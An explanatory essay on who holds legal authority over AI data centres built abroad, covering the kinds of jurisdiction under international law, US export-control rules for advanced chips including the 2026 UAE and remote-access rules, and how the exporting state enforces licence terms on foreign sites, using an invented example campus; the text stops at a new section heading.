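# Who has authority over an AI data centre abroad: export licences, model weights, host-state power and labour law

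## The site, the parties and the kinds of jurisdiction

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses specialised chips for training and running AI models. Many are outside the country whose law controls the export of the chips. The exporting state, usually the United States for the most advanced chips, and the host state, where the chips run, then both have a claim to authority over them. The company that trained the models on the site also has some control over them, and employment law protects the people who work there.

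Companies build AI data centres abroad for practical reasons. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), connecting to the grid can take years in parts of the United States, some communities there oppose new data centres, and models respond faster to users near the data centre. Gulf states also offer cheap energy and investment capital. In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build large AI data centres there. The legal difficulty with all such projects is working out who may give orders about the site and which of those orders anyone can carry out.

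### What stands on the site and who owns it

From the air, an AI data centre looks like a warehouse with an unusual amount of machinery around it. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks these sites by satellite, looks for cooling units on the roof or beside the walls, rows of diesel generators for backup power, and an electrical substation, according to its *Methodology*. Inside, racks of servers hold the chips, and a network connects them.

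The most valuable asset on the site may be a file of model weights, the learned numbers that make an AI model work. Anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model. The site also stores customers' data, from business records to the questions users type in. Brookings lists chips, proprietary software, training data and weights as targets for spies and thieves, and notes that some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are small enough to smuggle.

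These parts rarely belong to one company. In its database, Epoch AI lists a site's chip owner, users, investors, builders and energy suppliers separately, and warns that the chip owner is ["not necessarily the owner or operator of the facility"](). For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, it lists Oracle as the owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. Outsiders often cannot find out who uses a site because the companies keep their rental deals secret.

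Abroad, the division tends to follow nationality. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a plan for the Emirati company G42 to build a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and run it with several American companies. The computing power is for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and other approved cloud providers. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 builds and OpenAI and Oracle operate, according to mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025).

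An operator is the company that runs a data centre or sells its computing power, and a developer is the company that trained a model and controls its weights. OpenAI is both at Stargate UAE. The operator's nationality matters a good deal for what follows. American companies operate 48% of the data centre projects outside the United States, by investment value, in the sample used in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026).

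### An example campus

Real contracts are mostly secret, so an invented site makes the legal questions easier to follow. The example campus draws 100 megawatts and has 35,000 advanced American chips. A host-state company owns the campus and the chips. An American cloud company operates the site, and an American developer rents most of the computing power and stores its model weights there. The owner employs the guards and the maintenance crew, and the operator employs the engineers who can touch the servers. The staff includes citizens of the host state, the United States, India, the Philippines and China.

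| Part of the campus | Owner | Who runs or uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Land, buildings, cooling, power supply | Host-state company | US operator |
| Chips, servers, network | Host-state company | US operator; the developer rents most of the capacity |
| Model weights | US developer | US developer, on the operator's servers |
| Customer data | Customers of the operator and the developer | The same customers, through both companies' services |

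The chip count is consistent with the power supply. Lenovo gives the cooling load of a rack with 72 of Nvidia's GB300 chips as 136 kilowatts, which is roughly the electricity the rack draws, since nearly all of it turns into heat. The campus needs 486 such racks, or about 66 megawatts. Epoch AI's formulas add 14% for other computing equipment, which makes 75 megawatts, then 20 to 40% for cooling and other overheads at peak, for a total of 90 to 106 megawatts. This counts each processor as one chip, as the industry usually does. Some product names refer to a module with two processors, and 35,000 of those would need about twice the power. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the campus costs a little under $3 billion, including about $2 billion for servers and network.

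The site's size is also plausible. Its number of chips matches what the United States approved for G42 and for the Saudi company Humain in November 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Its power is half the first 200 megawatts that Stargate UAE's developer expected to switch on in 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*.

Sites of this size may also become more common in the Gulf. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. In September, planners were redrawing the Abu Dhabi campus as a network of smaller, better protected sites, according to a Reuters report cited in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan.

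### Three powers

Lawyers use the word "jurisdiction" for three different powers of a state, and much confusion about data centres comes from failing to distinguish them. The usual American reference is the Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 2018. It is not a statute or a treaty. On questions of international law, its drafters tried to record custom, meaning what states do because they believe the law requires it. A panel of foreign lawyers advised them.

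*The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) describes three kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make law for people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to apply law to someone, mostly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel people to obey.

On the example campus, the United States exercises jurisdiction to prescribe when it issues a regulation forbidding the owner to pass its chips to a Chinese company. A host-state labour court exercises jurisdiction to adjudicate when it rules on an engineer's dismissal. Host-state police exercise jurisdiction to enforce when they carry a server out of the building. International law limits each kind of jurisdiction differently, so a state can have one of them over a site and lack another.

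### The Lotus case

The classic authority on these limits is a case about a shipping accident. On the night of 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The Turkish ship broke in two and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds.

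France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, agreed with Turkey. It held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless a rule permits it. But inside its own borders, a state has "a wide measure of discretion" to extend its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to people, property and acts abroad. This second point is the Lotus principle, under which a state may do what international law does not forbid.

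Turkish criminal law applied to Demons, a Frenchman on a French ship at sea, partly because the collision took effect on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory. Turkish police enforced that law within Turkey, where they arrested him.

States have since moved away from the wider reading of the judgment. According to Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018), a state now needs a "genuine connection" with whatever it wants to make rules for. The burden has partly shifted towards what France wanted, at least for the power to make rules.

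### Grounds for making rules

A genuine connection usually takes one of six forms, four of which matter for a data centre. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists all six with examples.

Territory is the plainest. The host state may make rules for everything on the campus, whoever owns it and wherever the chips came from.

A state may regulate its own citizens, residents and companies abroad on the basis of nationality. The United States may therefore make rules for the operator, the developer and the American engineers. Under its Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, American prosecutors could bring a case if the operator's American manager bribed a host-state inspector to speed up a permit, even though the money never left the host state. China and India may likewise make rules for their own citizens on the staff.

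The effects ground covers conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home. Competition law is the standard example, since companies that fix prices in one country can raise them in another.

Under the protective principle, a state may apply its law to foreigners abroad whose conduct threatens its security or a few other basic interests. Counterfeiting and espionage are the classic cases. An American rule against handing advanced chips to a hostile army fits the principle fairly well, as does a rule against stealing model weights for a foreign intelligence service.

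(The remaining grounds are crimes against a state's nationals abroad, which would cover a terrorist attack on American engineers, and offences such as piracy and genocide that any state may punish.)

This list does not include a thing's origin as a basis for jurisdiction. The United States can rely on nationality when the American operator moves chips to a new customer, but not when the host-state owner sells the same chips to a neighbour. No American is involved in that sale and nothing happens on American soil, so the United States has to argue from effects or from its own security. That may well succeed for chips with military uses, but it is a weaker argument than nationality.

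Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not say more about how strong a connection must be, and doubts, for example, that a dollar payment is enough if it only passes through an American bank. But Ryngaert also notes that the test allows new grounds if enough states come to accept them. It is therefore debatable whether American origin alone is a sufficient connection, so a careful exporting state will also want the owner's written consent to its conditions.

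### Why several states can regulate one site

More than one state can have jurisdiction on these grounds at the same time. The host state can require the operator to keep certain records on the campus while the United States requires it to send copies home, and both rules can be lawful. Customary international law does not rank them. The 1987 edition of the Restatement told states to weigh their interests against those of other states and not to regulate where doing so would be unreasonable. The fourth edition dropped this as a rule of international law, finding that states did not behave as if bound by it.

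Ryngaert accepts that finding but thinks the drafters went too far, because general principles such as non-intervention, proportionality and the ban on abusing rights still require some restraint. That may be right, but these principles give a data centre operator little to rely on when it receives conflicting orders from two states. Domestic law sets more practical limits. American courts, for example, presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise.

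The power to judge has looser limits still. Dodge (2018), one of the Restatement's drafters, argues in *The Customary International Law of Jurisdiction in the Restatement (Fourth)* that customary international law hardly restricts this power outside the rules on immunity, which shield foreign states and some of their officials from suit. Ryngaert holds that international law at least potentially restricts courts in civil cases too. On both views, a dispute between the owner and the operator of the example campus could go to the courts of either country, and a court in one might apply the law of the other.

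### Why normally only the host can use force

The overlap does not extend to enforcement. Under section 432 of the Restatement, which keeps the first half of the Lotus judgment almost unchanged, a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without that state's consent. American officials may not search the example campus, seize its chips or arrest its engineers on their own authority, even if someone there is plainly breaking a valid American rule. The host state's police can do all of this under local law.

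The exporting state can still act at home, against people and companies within its reach. American courts order persons in the United States to produce information held abroad, and Dodge treats such an order as enforcement inside the United States. The briefs that several foreign governments filed in the *Microsoft* case, before the Supreme Court in 2018, support this view. The case concerned a warrant for data in another country, and none of those governments, including Ireland, described the warrant as enforcement on foreign territory.

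On that view, an American court may order the operator's head office to hand over the campus's access logs, but an American agent who entered the server hall and copied the same logs without the host's permission would violate international law. The difference matters most when the recipient of an order has no office, money or staff in the United States, as may be true of the campus's owner.

### Four layers of authority

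Four layers of authority meet on the campus, and each attaches to something different.

- The export licence attaches to an item, the chip, and sets conditions on where it may go and who may use it.
- The developer's control attaches to information, the model weights, which a thief can copy without moving any hardware.
- The host state's power attaches to territory, and so covers every person and object on the campus for as long as they are there.
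- Employment law attaches to the relationship between a worker and an employer, so two engineers who share a shift can have different rights.

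## What an export licence attaches to and what it requires

An American export licence lets named parties send specified goods abroad for a stated use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants it under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules for civilian goods that also have military uses. To decide whether the example campus needs one, a lawyer must establish whether the EAR cover its chips, how BIS classifies them, and whether anything done with them counts as an export. The answer then depends on the country, the recipient and the use, and BIS changed the rules on all three in the second half of 2026.

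### Why the rules cover a chip made in Taiwan

The EAR cover goods located in the United States and goods of American origin, wherever they go. These two categories alone would leave out most AI chips. Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the chipmaker TSMC has made most of them in Taiwan, and a finished server can travel to Abu Dhabi without passing through the United States.

The foreign direct product rule brings these chips under the EAR. It covers foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. Leading chip factories all depend on American design software and production machines, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, whoever designed it. BIS kept the version for advanced chips, which applies worldwide, when it rewrote its chip controls in November 2026, according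 to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A chip also stays under the EAR after its first sale. If the campus's owner sells 500 chips to a broker, who sells them on, the chips are still subject to American rules when they reach the last buyer, even if none of the parties is American. BIS applies this rule despite the doubts about whether origin is a valid basis for jurisdiction.

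### How BIS classifies a chip

BIS gives every controlled item a number on its Commerce Control List. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and the circuit boards and computers that contain them are 4A090. BIS first restricted these chips in October 2022 and revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The main test since then has been total processing performance (TPP):

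TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. The formula has a 2 in it because each multiply-accumulate consists of a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets usually count those two separately already, so for their figures the formula becomes the advertised speed times the bit length. Many chips run at several bit lengths, and for those the highest result counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros in the data does not count.

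Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The strictest category, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with a lot of computing power for their area. The H100 dates from 2022, and newer chips exceed the threshold by more.

### What counts as an export

The EAR require a licence for events, and four kinds matter on the campus:

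- An export is a shipment out of the United States.
- A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, which covers the trip from a Taiwanese factory to the Gulf as well as a later sale to a neighbouring state.
- An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country. The chips can stay in the same rack.
- A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, which BIS treats as an export to that person's country. The equivalent abroad, when the person comes from a third country, is a deemed reexport. Both concern know-how, such as design files, so an engineer who merely runs a program on a chip has not received one.

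The owner of a lawfully delivered chip can keep using it without a new licence until another event requires one. But the EAR forbid people to use or service goods they know were exported in violation of the rules.

In 2026, that prohibition could have forced some data centres to stop using chips they already had. On 31 May, BIS issued guidance that chips need a licence whenever the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5 (the states under an American arms embargo, including China), wherever the recipient's data centre is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023. BIS later moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, so a company could easily have concluded that the requirement had lapsed too. According to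 Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*, BIS told data centres that had received such chips without a licence that they could keep using them until further notice.

### The rule for the United Arab Emirates

In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to require licences for advanced chips worldwide and set limits by country through the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the rule and, until November 2026, instead required licences for a shorter list of destinations, including the UAE.

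On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, whose members receive much more favourable treatment. That move alone would have removed the UAE from the destinations where BIS enforced the licence requirement, so BIS kept a separate requirement for it. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* still requires a licence for advanced chips to go to the UAE or change hands there, unless the "ultimate consignee and all end users" are approved. The ultimate consignee is, roughly, the party abroad that takes delivery on its own account.

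Supplement No. 8 to Part 740 of the EAR lists the approved recipients. It covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is not listed.

The only Emirati companies on the list are G42 and Core42, and their approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again. Any other company can ask to be added by requesting an advisory opinion, BIS's written answer to a question about how the rules apply. The Commerce Secretary must consult the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. BIS has also promised a favourable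 review of licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

Suppose the example campus is in Abu Dhabi and an unlisted Emirati company owns the chips. Delivery then needs a licence even if Microsoft operates the site, because the owner takes delivery and is not on the list. If Microsoft buys the same chips for the same building, it needs no licence as long as any other end users are also approved. At Stargate UAE, G42, OpenAI and Oracle are all on the list, so the project has licence-free access until at least April. If G42's approval then lapses, under the usual logic of the EAR the chips already installed could keep running, but new deliveries to G42 would need licences.

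### What the Gulf licences required

BIS can attach conditions to a licence, and the licence holder must pass them on in writing to the other parties they bind. The Commerce Department's November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain limited each company to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips and were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) quotes the same phrase. Little else about the conditions is public because American law keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders do not know whether inspectors may enter the sites or which tenants are banned.

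The Gulf licences could well require customer checks like those BIS set out in the Federal Register in January 2026 for companies seeking to ship certain chips to China. Under those rules, the recipient must check its customers thoroughly so that nobody on a prohibited list gains remote access. The rules also cap shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the seller's shipments of that chip to customers for use in the United States. Morgan Lewis finds that the Trump administration has in practice imposed many of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements case by case, while declining to enforce the rule itself.

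The July rule changed G42's position more than Humain's. Humain is not in the UAE and still depends on its licence, while G42 can receive new chips without a licence, and so without licence conditions. The conditions of G42's 2025 licence presumably still apply to the chips it received under that licence, so identical chips in one hall could be subject to different terms.

### The Validated End User programme

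The Data Center Validated End User (VEU) programme provides the most detailed public statement of what BIS would like from a foreign data centre. Once BIS approved an operator, suppliers could ship to it without separate licences. An analysis on JD Supra explains that the AI Diffusion Rule revised the programme in January 2025 and added long guidelines. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the guidelines as they stood in August 2026.

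Under those guidelines, an operator could not pass its chips to any entity in or from an arms-embargoed state. It had to report each February and August how many chips it had bought, moved and installed at every site, including those it had lost, broken or resold, and keep its records for five years. BIS could inspect the records and the buildings. American companies with a worldwide approval could keep no more than half of their AI computing power outside the United States. Similar companies from its closest allies could keep no more than 7% of theirs in any one country outside that group.

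The security requirements were close to those for sensitive American government systems. An accredited assessor had to certify the site every year. Guards had to patrol day and night, unless the operator had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time, and the server area could not have windows. The operator also needed procedures to "prevent seizure of chips", a difficult requirement to meet because its own government might be the one seizing them. Perhaps for this reason, operators based outside the closest allies could join only if their government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke their status if either government withdrew.

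It is uncertain whether any of this survived the repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter, reports in one place that BIS removed the whole Data Center VEU framework and in another that it removed only the caps. Morrison Foerster write that BIS removed "most" of the 2025 rule. The long guidelines came from that rule, so they were very probably removed with it. A simpler form of the programme predates the rule and could in principle have survived, but an operator would be unwise to rely on that. The guidelines are still useful as a record of what American officials thought a secure site needed, and BIS can write any of them into an individual licence.

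### The rule of 19 November 2026

The repeal was one part of a larger measure, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect at once while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. It also ended the export control on model weights. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that American official documents now use for AI.)

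Under the new rule, advanced chips need a licence to go to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on to prohibited users. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the party that ships or transfers the chips files reports. The reports are monthly, and the first cycle began on 1 December 2026, according to Gayed. An American cloud company could therefore buy 35,000 chips for a campus in Malaysia without a licence if the reports are filed, while a Malaysian company buying the same chips for another hall there would need one.

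The other new requirement, § 744.24, applies to data centres anywhere in the world and concerns who rents the chips. BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the EAR (Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore rent one in Malaysia.

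The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) estimates in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that 32% of working data centre capacity in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has a Chinese owner or tenant. This estimate is rough, because the figure could be as high as 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. Garcia Herrero also cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026.

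The licence requirement still attaches to the chip itself, and BIS did not declare that renting one out is an export. A company needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer a chip if it knows the chip will be used in a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed state. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot protect itself by asking no questions. BIS expects data centres and chip sellers to trace who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. It will consider licence applications case by case.

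Foreign-made goods ordinarily fall outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of their value. But Morrison Foerster explain that § 744.24 covers an American chip even after someone has built it into a foreign machine, so this exemption does not help.

### When the use changes after delivery

A chip that arrived lawfully may need a licence years later if its end use changes, even if the hardware doesn't move. Suppose the campus's operator signs a contract in March 2027 to supply a Chinese company with the output of 1,000 GB300 chips. The operator's staff may only change some settings in the software that assigns jobs to servers. BIS still treats the change of end use as an in-country transfer, so the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must obtain a licence first.

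That wording leaves the companies to work out which of them should apply, so the owner and operator would do well to settle this in their contract. According to Morrison Foerster, the requirement applies whether or not the company holding the chips took part in the original purchase. A host-state company that bought used servers from another host-state company would still need US government permission to rent them to a Chinese customer in the same country. Of all the new provisions, this one has the weakest link to American territory or nationality.

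BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose the products a shop displays or the next video a social network plays, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) notes that the customer must use its access only for that purpose and that the exemption comes with reporting requirements. The exemption could matter a great deal for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and a large tenant in Southeast Asia. It may also be the hardest part of the rule to check, because the same chips can train a language model and cloud companies generally avoid looking at what their customers compute.

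Data centres that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they continue without one, they will "face future export restrictions". This threat is milder than one might expect, perhaps because it is not obvious which export the operator would have made without a licence. Continuing an existing service involves no new delivery and no change of use. The threat could still be effective, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose customers.

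### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

The threshold amounts to only a few racks of recent chips. The table shows the threshold divided by the TPP of each of three Nvidia products and compares the results with the example campus.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | Share of a 35,000-chip campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 2.2% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 | 1.0% |
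| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 60,000 | 201 | 0.6% |

The figure for the B200 is based on 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second. BIS uses a chip's highest result, which for the GB300 is based on 15,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. A campus with 35,000 GB300 chips totals 2.1 billion TPP, or 175 times the threshold. Three of its 486 racks are enough to exceed the threshold, and together they draw about 0.4 megawatts of the site's 100.

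BIS justified the control by citing the risk that companies in these states will train or run advanced models. The threshold is far below what training a leading model takes. At 16-bit precision and 40% of their peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the training compute that the repealed AI Diffusion Rule used to identify an advanced model. But the same chips can adapt an existing model or run one for many users. The threshold therefore covers almost any serious Chinese tenant, and Garcia Herrero likewise concludes that it covers almost any AI data centre.

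The limit applies to the computing power that goes to customers from the restricted states, so a huge campus with no such customers is unaffected. An operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer over several buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources and balance work over a network. It could be harder to stop a Chinese company from renting 200 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. Morrison Foerster says the industry should comment on the threshold and the method of adding up. Until BIS clarifies them, a careful operator will count all its Chinese customers together.

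### Is a tenant an end user?

In the UAE, chips can be delivered without a licence only if all end users are approved. It therefore matters most there whether the EAR treat a tenant, such as the example campus's developer, as an "end user". If they do, Anthropic could not rent an entire hall from an approved operator without undermining the basis for the licence-free delivery.

The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who receives the goods and ultimately uses them. The developer uses the chips, in the sense that only its models run on them. But it has not received them, because they stay in the operator's racks and the operator's engineers replace them when they fail. BIS's 2009 advice supports this reading, since it treated computing power as separate from the machine that supplies it.

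On the broad reading, every customer of a cloud company is an end user, so Microsoft would lose its licence-free treatment as soon as a bank in Dubai rented a single chip, because the bank is not on the list. BIS is very unlikely to have intended this, since several of the eight companies it approved sell cloud services. And if Chinese tenants had already been end users, the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies would have covered much of what BIS wrote § 744.24 to cover.

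BIS may not accept that last point. It calls § 744.24 a "logical extension of existing controls", and Morrison Foerster says the November rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments with Chinese remote users. Some of those deployments probably gave the tenant much more control than a login provides. A company that rents a locked cage of servers, holds the administrator passwords and decides who may touch the machines has something close to possession.

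The narrow reading therefore looks right for ordinary cloud customers but much less secure for a tenant with that kind of control. The developer on the example campus falls between the two, though closer to the cloud customer, because the operator keeps possession of the servers. Since the equipment is worth a few billion dollars, it would be sensible to ask BIS for an advisory opinion before delivery.

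The companies' interests are different in the five countries of the November rule, where Morrison Foerster describes the exemption as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users". If either is enough, a Malaysian owner with an American tenant would want the tenant to count as an end user, so that the owner's chips can arrive without a licence. A cloud company with sites in both regions may want its tenants to count as end users in these five countries but not in the other region.

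### Chinese tenants at approved sites in the UAE

In July 2026 an article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, criticised the UAE rule for removing limits on Chinese remote access. While G42 needed a licence to receive chips, BIS could require it to keep Chinese companies out of the system. Once G42 no longer needed one, BIS could no longer use a licence to impose that condition. It is not public whether G42's 2025 licence contained the condition, though it would be rather odd for strict security requirements for a Gulf data centre to omit it.

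As a safeguard, BIS stated in the Federal Register that approval "does not overcome" the requirements in Part 744 of the EAR, which restrict particular uses and users. In July, Part 744 covered military and weapons uses, for example, and companies on BIS's blacklist, the Entity List. BIS had also warned in May 2025 that chips might need a licence if a cloud company would use them to train AI for a Chinese customer's military intelligence or weapons work. None of this covered an ordinary Chinese technology company that wanted to rent a thousand chips for commercial purposes, and Wiley confirms that American controls did not bar such rentals before November. The criticism was therefore largely correct when it appeared. The best reply was that a Chinese tenant might count as an unapproved end user, but this depended on the doubtful broad reading.

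The November rule addresses most of the criticism. BIS put § 744.24 in Part 744, so the safeguard now has a licence requirement to apply to. G42, Microsoft and every other approved company in the UAE need a licence to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, even though they need none to receive the chips. The gap remains below that level, so up to 200 GB300 chips at an approved site can serve Chinese companies without a licence.

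BIS also knows less about these sites than it could under a licence. The monthly reports under the November rule cover the five new countries, and the July rule requires no regular reports on chips that enter the UAE without a licence. If G42 rented out a thousand chips to a Chinese company without permission, BIS would have to find out from an inspection, an informant or a record that someone was required to keep.

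## How the exporting state enforces its terms on foreign ground

The United States can forbid the owner of the example campus to rent chips to a Chinese company, but American officials cannot enter the server hall to check whether the owner has obeyed. BIS therefore has to enforce the ban indirectly, for example through chip sellers, the American parents of foreign operators, its control over later shipments and the host government.

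### Reports and customer checks

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets much of its information from companies in the supply chain, which need its goodwill to stay in business. The checks begin at the chip factory. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025) requires factories to vet new customers before supplying chips that may be advanced enough to need a licence, and to report on transactions with newer customers who may pose a higher risk. One aim is to catch front companies ordering chips for blacklisted buyers. In November 2026 BIS tightened these rules for chip designers in countries where AI chips need a licence. Chip sellers and data centres must also check their customers.

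The weakness is that a seller usually knows its buyer but not what happens to the servers two sales later. If the buyer lies about where they are going, the paperwork looks fine until somebody visits the site. The seller also earns money from the sale, so it has little reason to check more than BIS requires.

### Visits to the site

BIS calls such a visit an end-use check. Officials visit the buyer before BIS grants a licence, to see whether the business is genuine, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are there. On the example campus, they could count the racks and compare serial numbers with the sales records.

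BIS posts export control officers at a few American embassies and consulates, including those in Singapore and the UAE, and each officer covers a region. They have no police powers in the host state. A licence can require the campus's owner to admit them, but the owner cannot consent on behalf of the host government. Many governments regard evidence-gathering by foreign officials as an exercise of state power, even when everyone on the site agrees to it.

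In October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a policy for governments that block its checks on how exported goods are used. If a government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which slows exports to the company and adds paperwork. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Penalising a company for its government's refusal may be unfair, but it gives the company a reason to lobby for the check.

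Even a successful visit covers only one day. An owner who knows the date can borrow servers or hide that some are missing, and inspectors learn little about who has been renting the hardware by counting it.

### Penalties on the operator's home company

An American operator is much easier to reach. BIS can fine its head office up to twice the value of an unlawful transaction. If the entire delivery of about $2 billion in servers to the example campus broke the rules, the theoretical maximum fine would be around $4 billion. Individuals who deliberately break the rules face up to 20 years in prison.

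American prosecutors use these powers. In March 2026 they charged three people, including a US citizen, with conspiring to divert US-assembled AI servers to China (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By mid-November, six investigations under the Trump administration had led to charges against 17 people for allegedly smuggling semiconductors worth billions of dollars (黃, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, 2026).

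The threat is much weaker against a host-state owner with no staff or money in the United States. Prosecutors can charge the owner, but must then wait for them to travel or for another state to extradite them. Extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and breaking an American licence condition may not be one in the host state.

### How many foreign sites have an American operator

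The survey by Richardson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often the United States can use an operator in this way. The researchers searched 193 countries for data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds outside the United States and found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 of them, worth $360 billion. They asked an AI search tool the same question about each country, checked the sources by hand, and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. Few projects publish their number of chips, so the survey uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity.

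| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of all investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies thus run relatively few projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Many projects have no identified operator, so the American share is uncertain. It is 48% of investment if none of those projects has an American operator and 84% if all of them do. By number of projects, the range is 18% to 71%.

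Richardson and colleagues also estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's computing capacity. They start from another source's estimate that 54% is on American soil and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The calculation assumes that investment tracks capacity and that the sample resembles the rest of the world. The researchers call the result an initial estimate, and the data predate the large Gulf agreements of 2025.

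The survey measures a legal connection, but operators differ in what they can do with it. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided cloud services. Their list of American operators includes Microsoft, which can close a cloud customer's account from another continent, and Equinix, which mostly rents out space and power for other companies' servers and may know little about what those servers are used for. Both could be fined, but only Microsoft could easily stop a prohibited customer.

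The survey also cannot show whether an operator would obey Washington if the host state objected. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States will have to negotiate such claims with host governments. They suggest that Washington encourage American companies to keep operating sites in important places, which makes sense because an owner that replaces its American operator with a local one removes that connection to the United States.

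### Blacklisting and refused shipments

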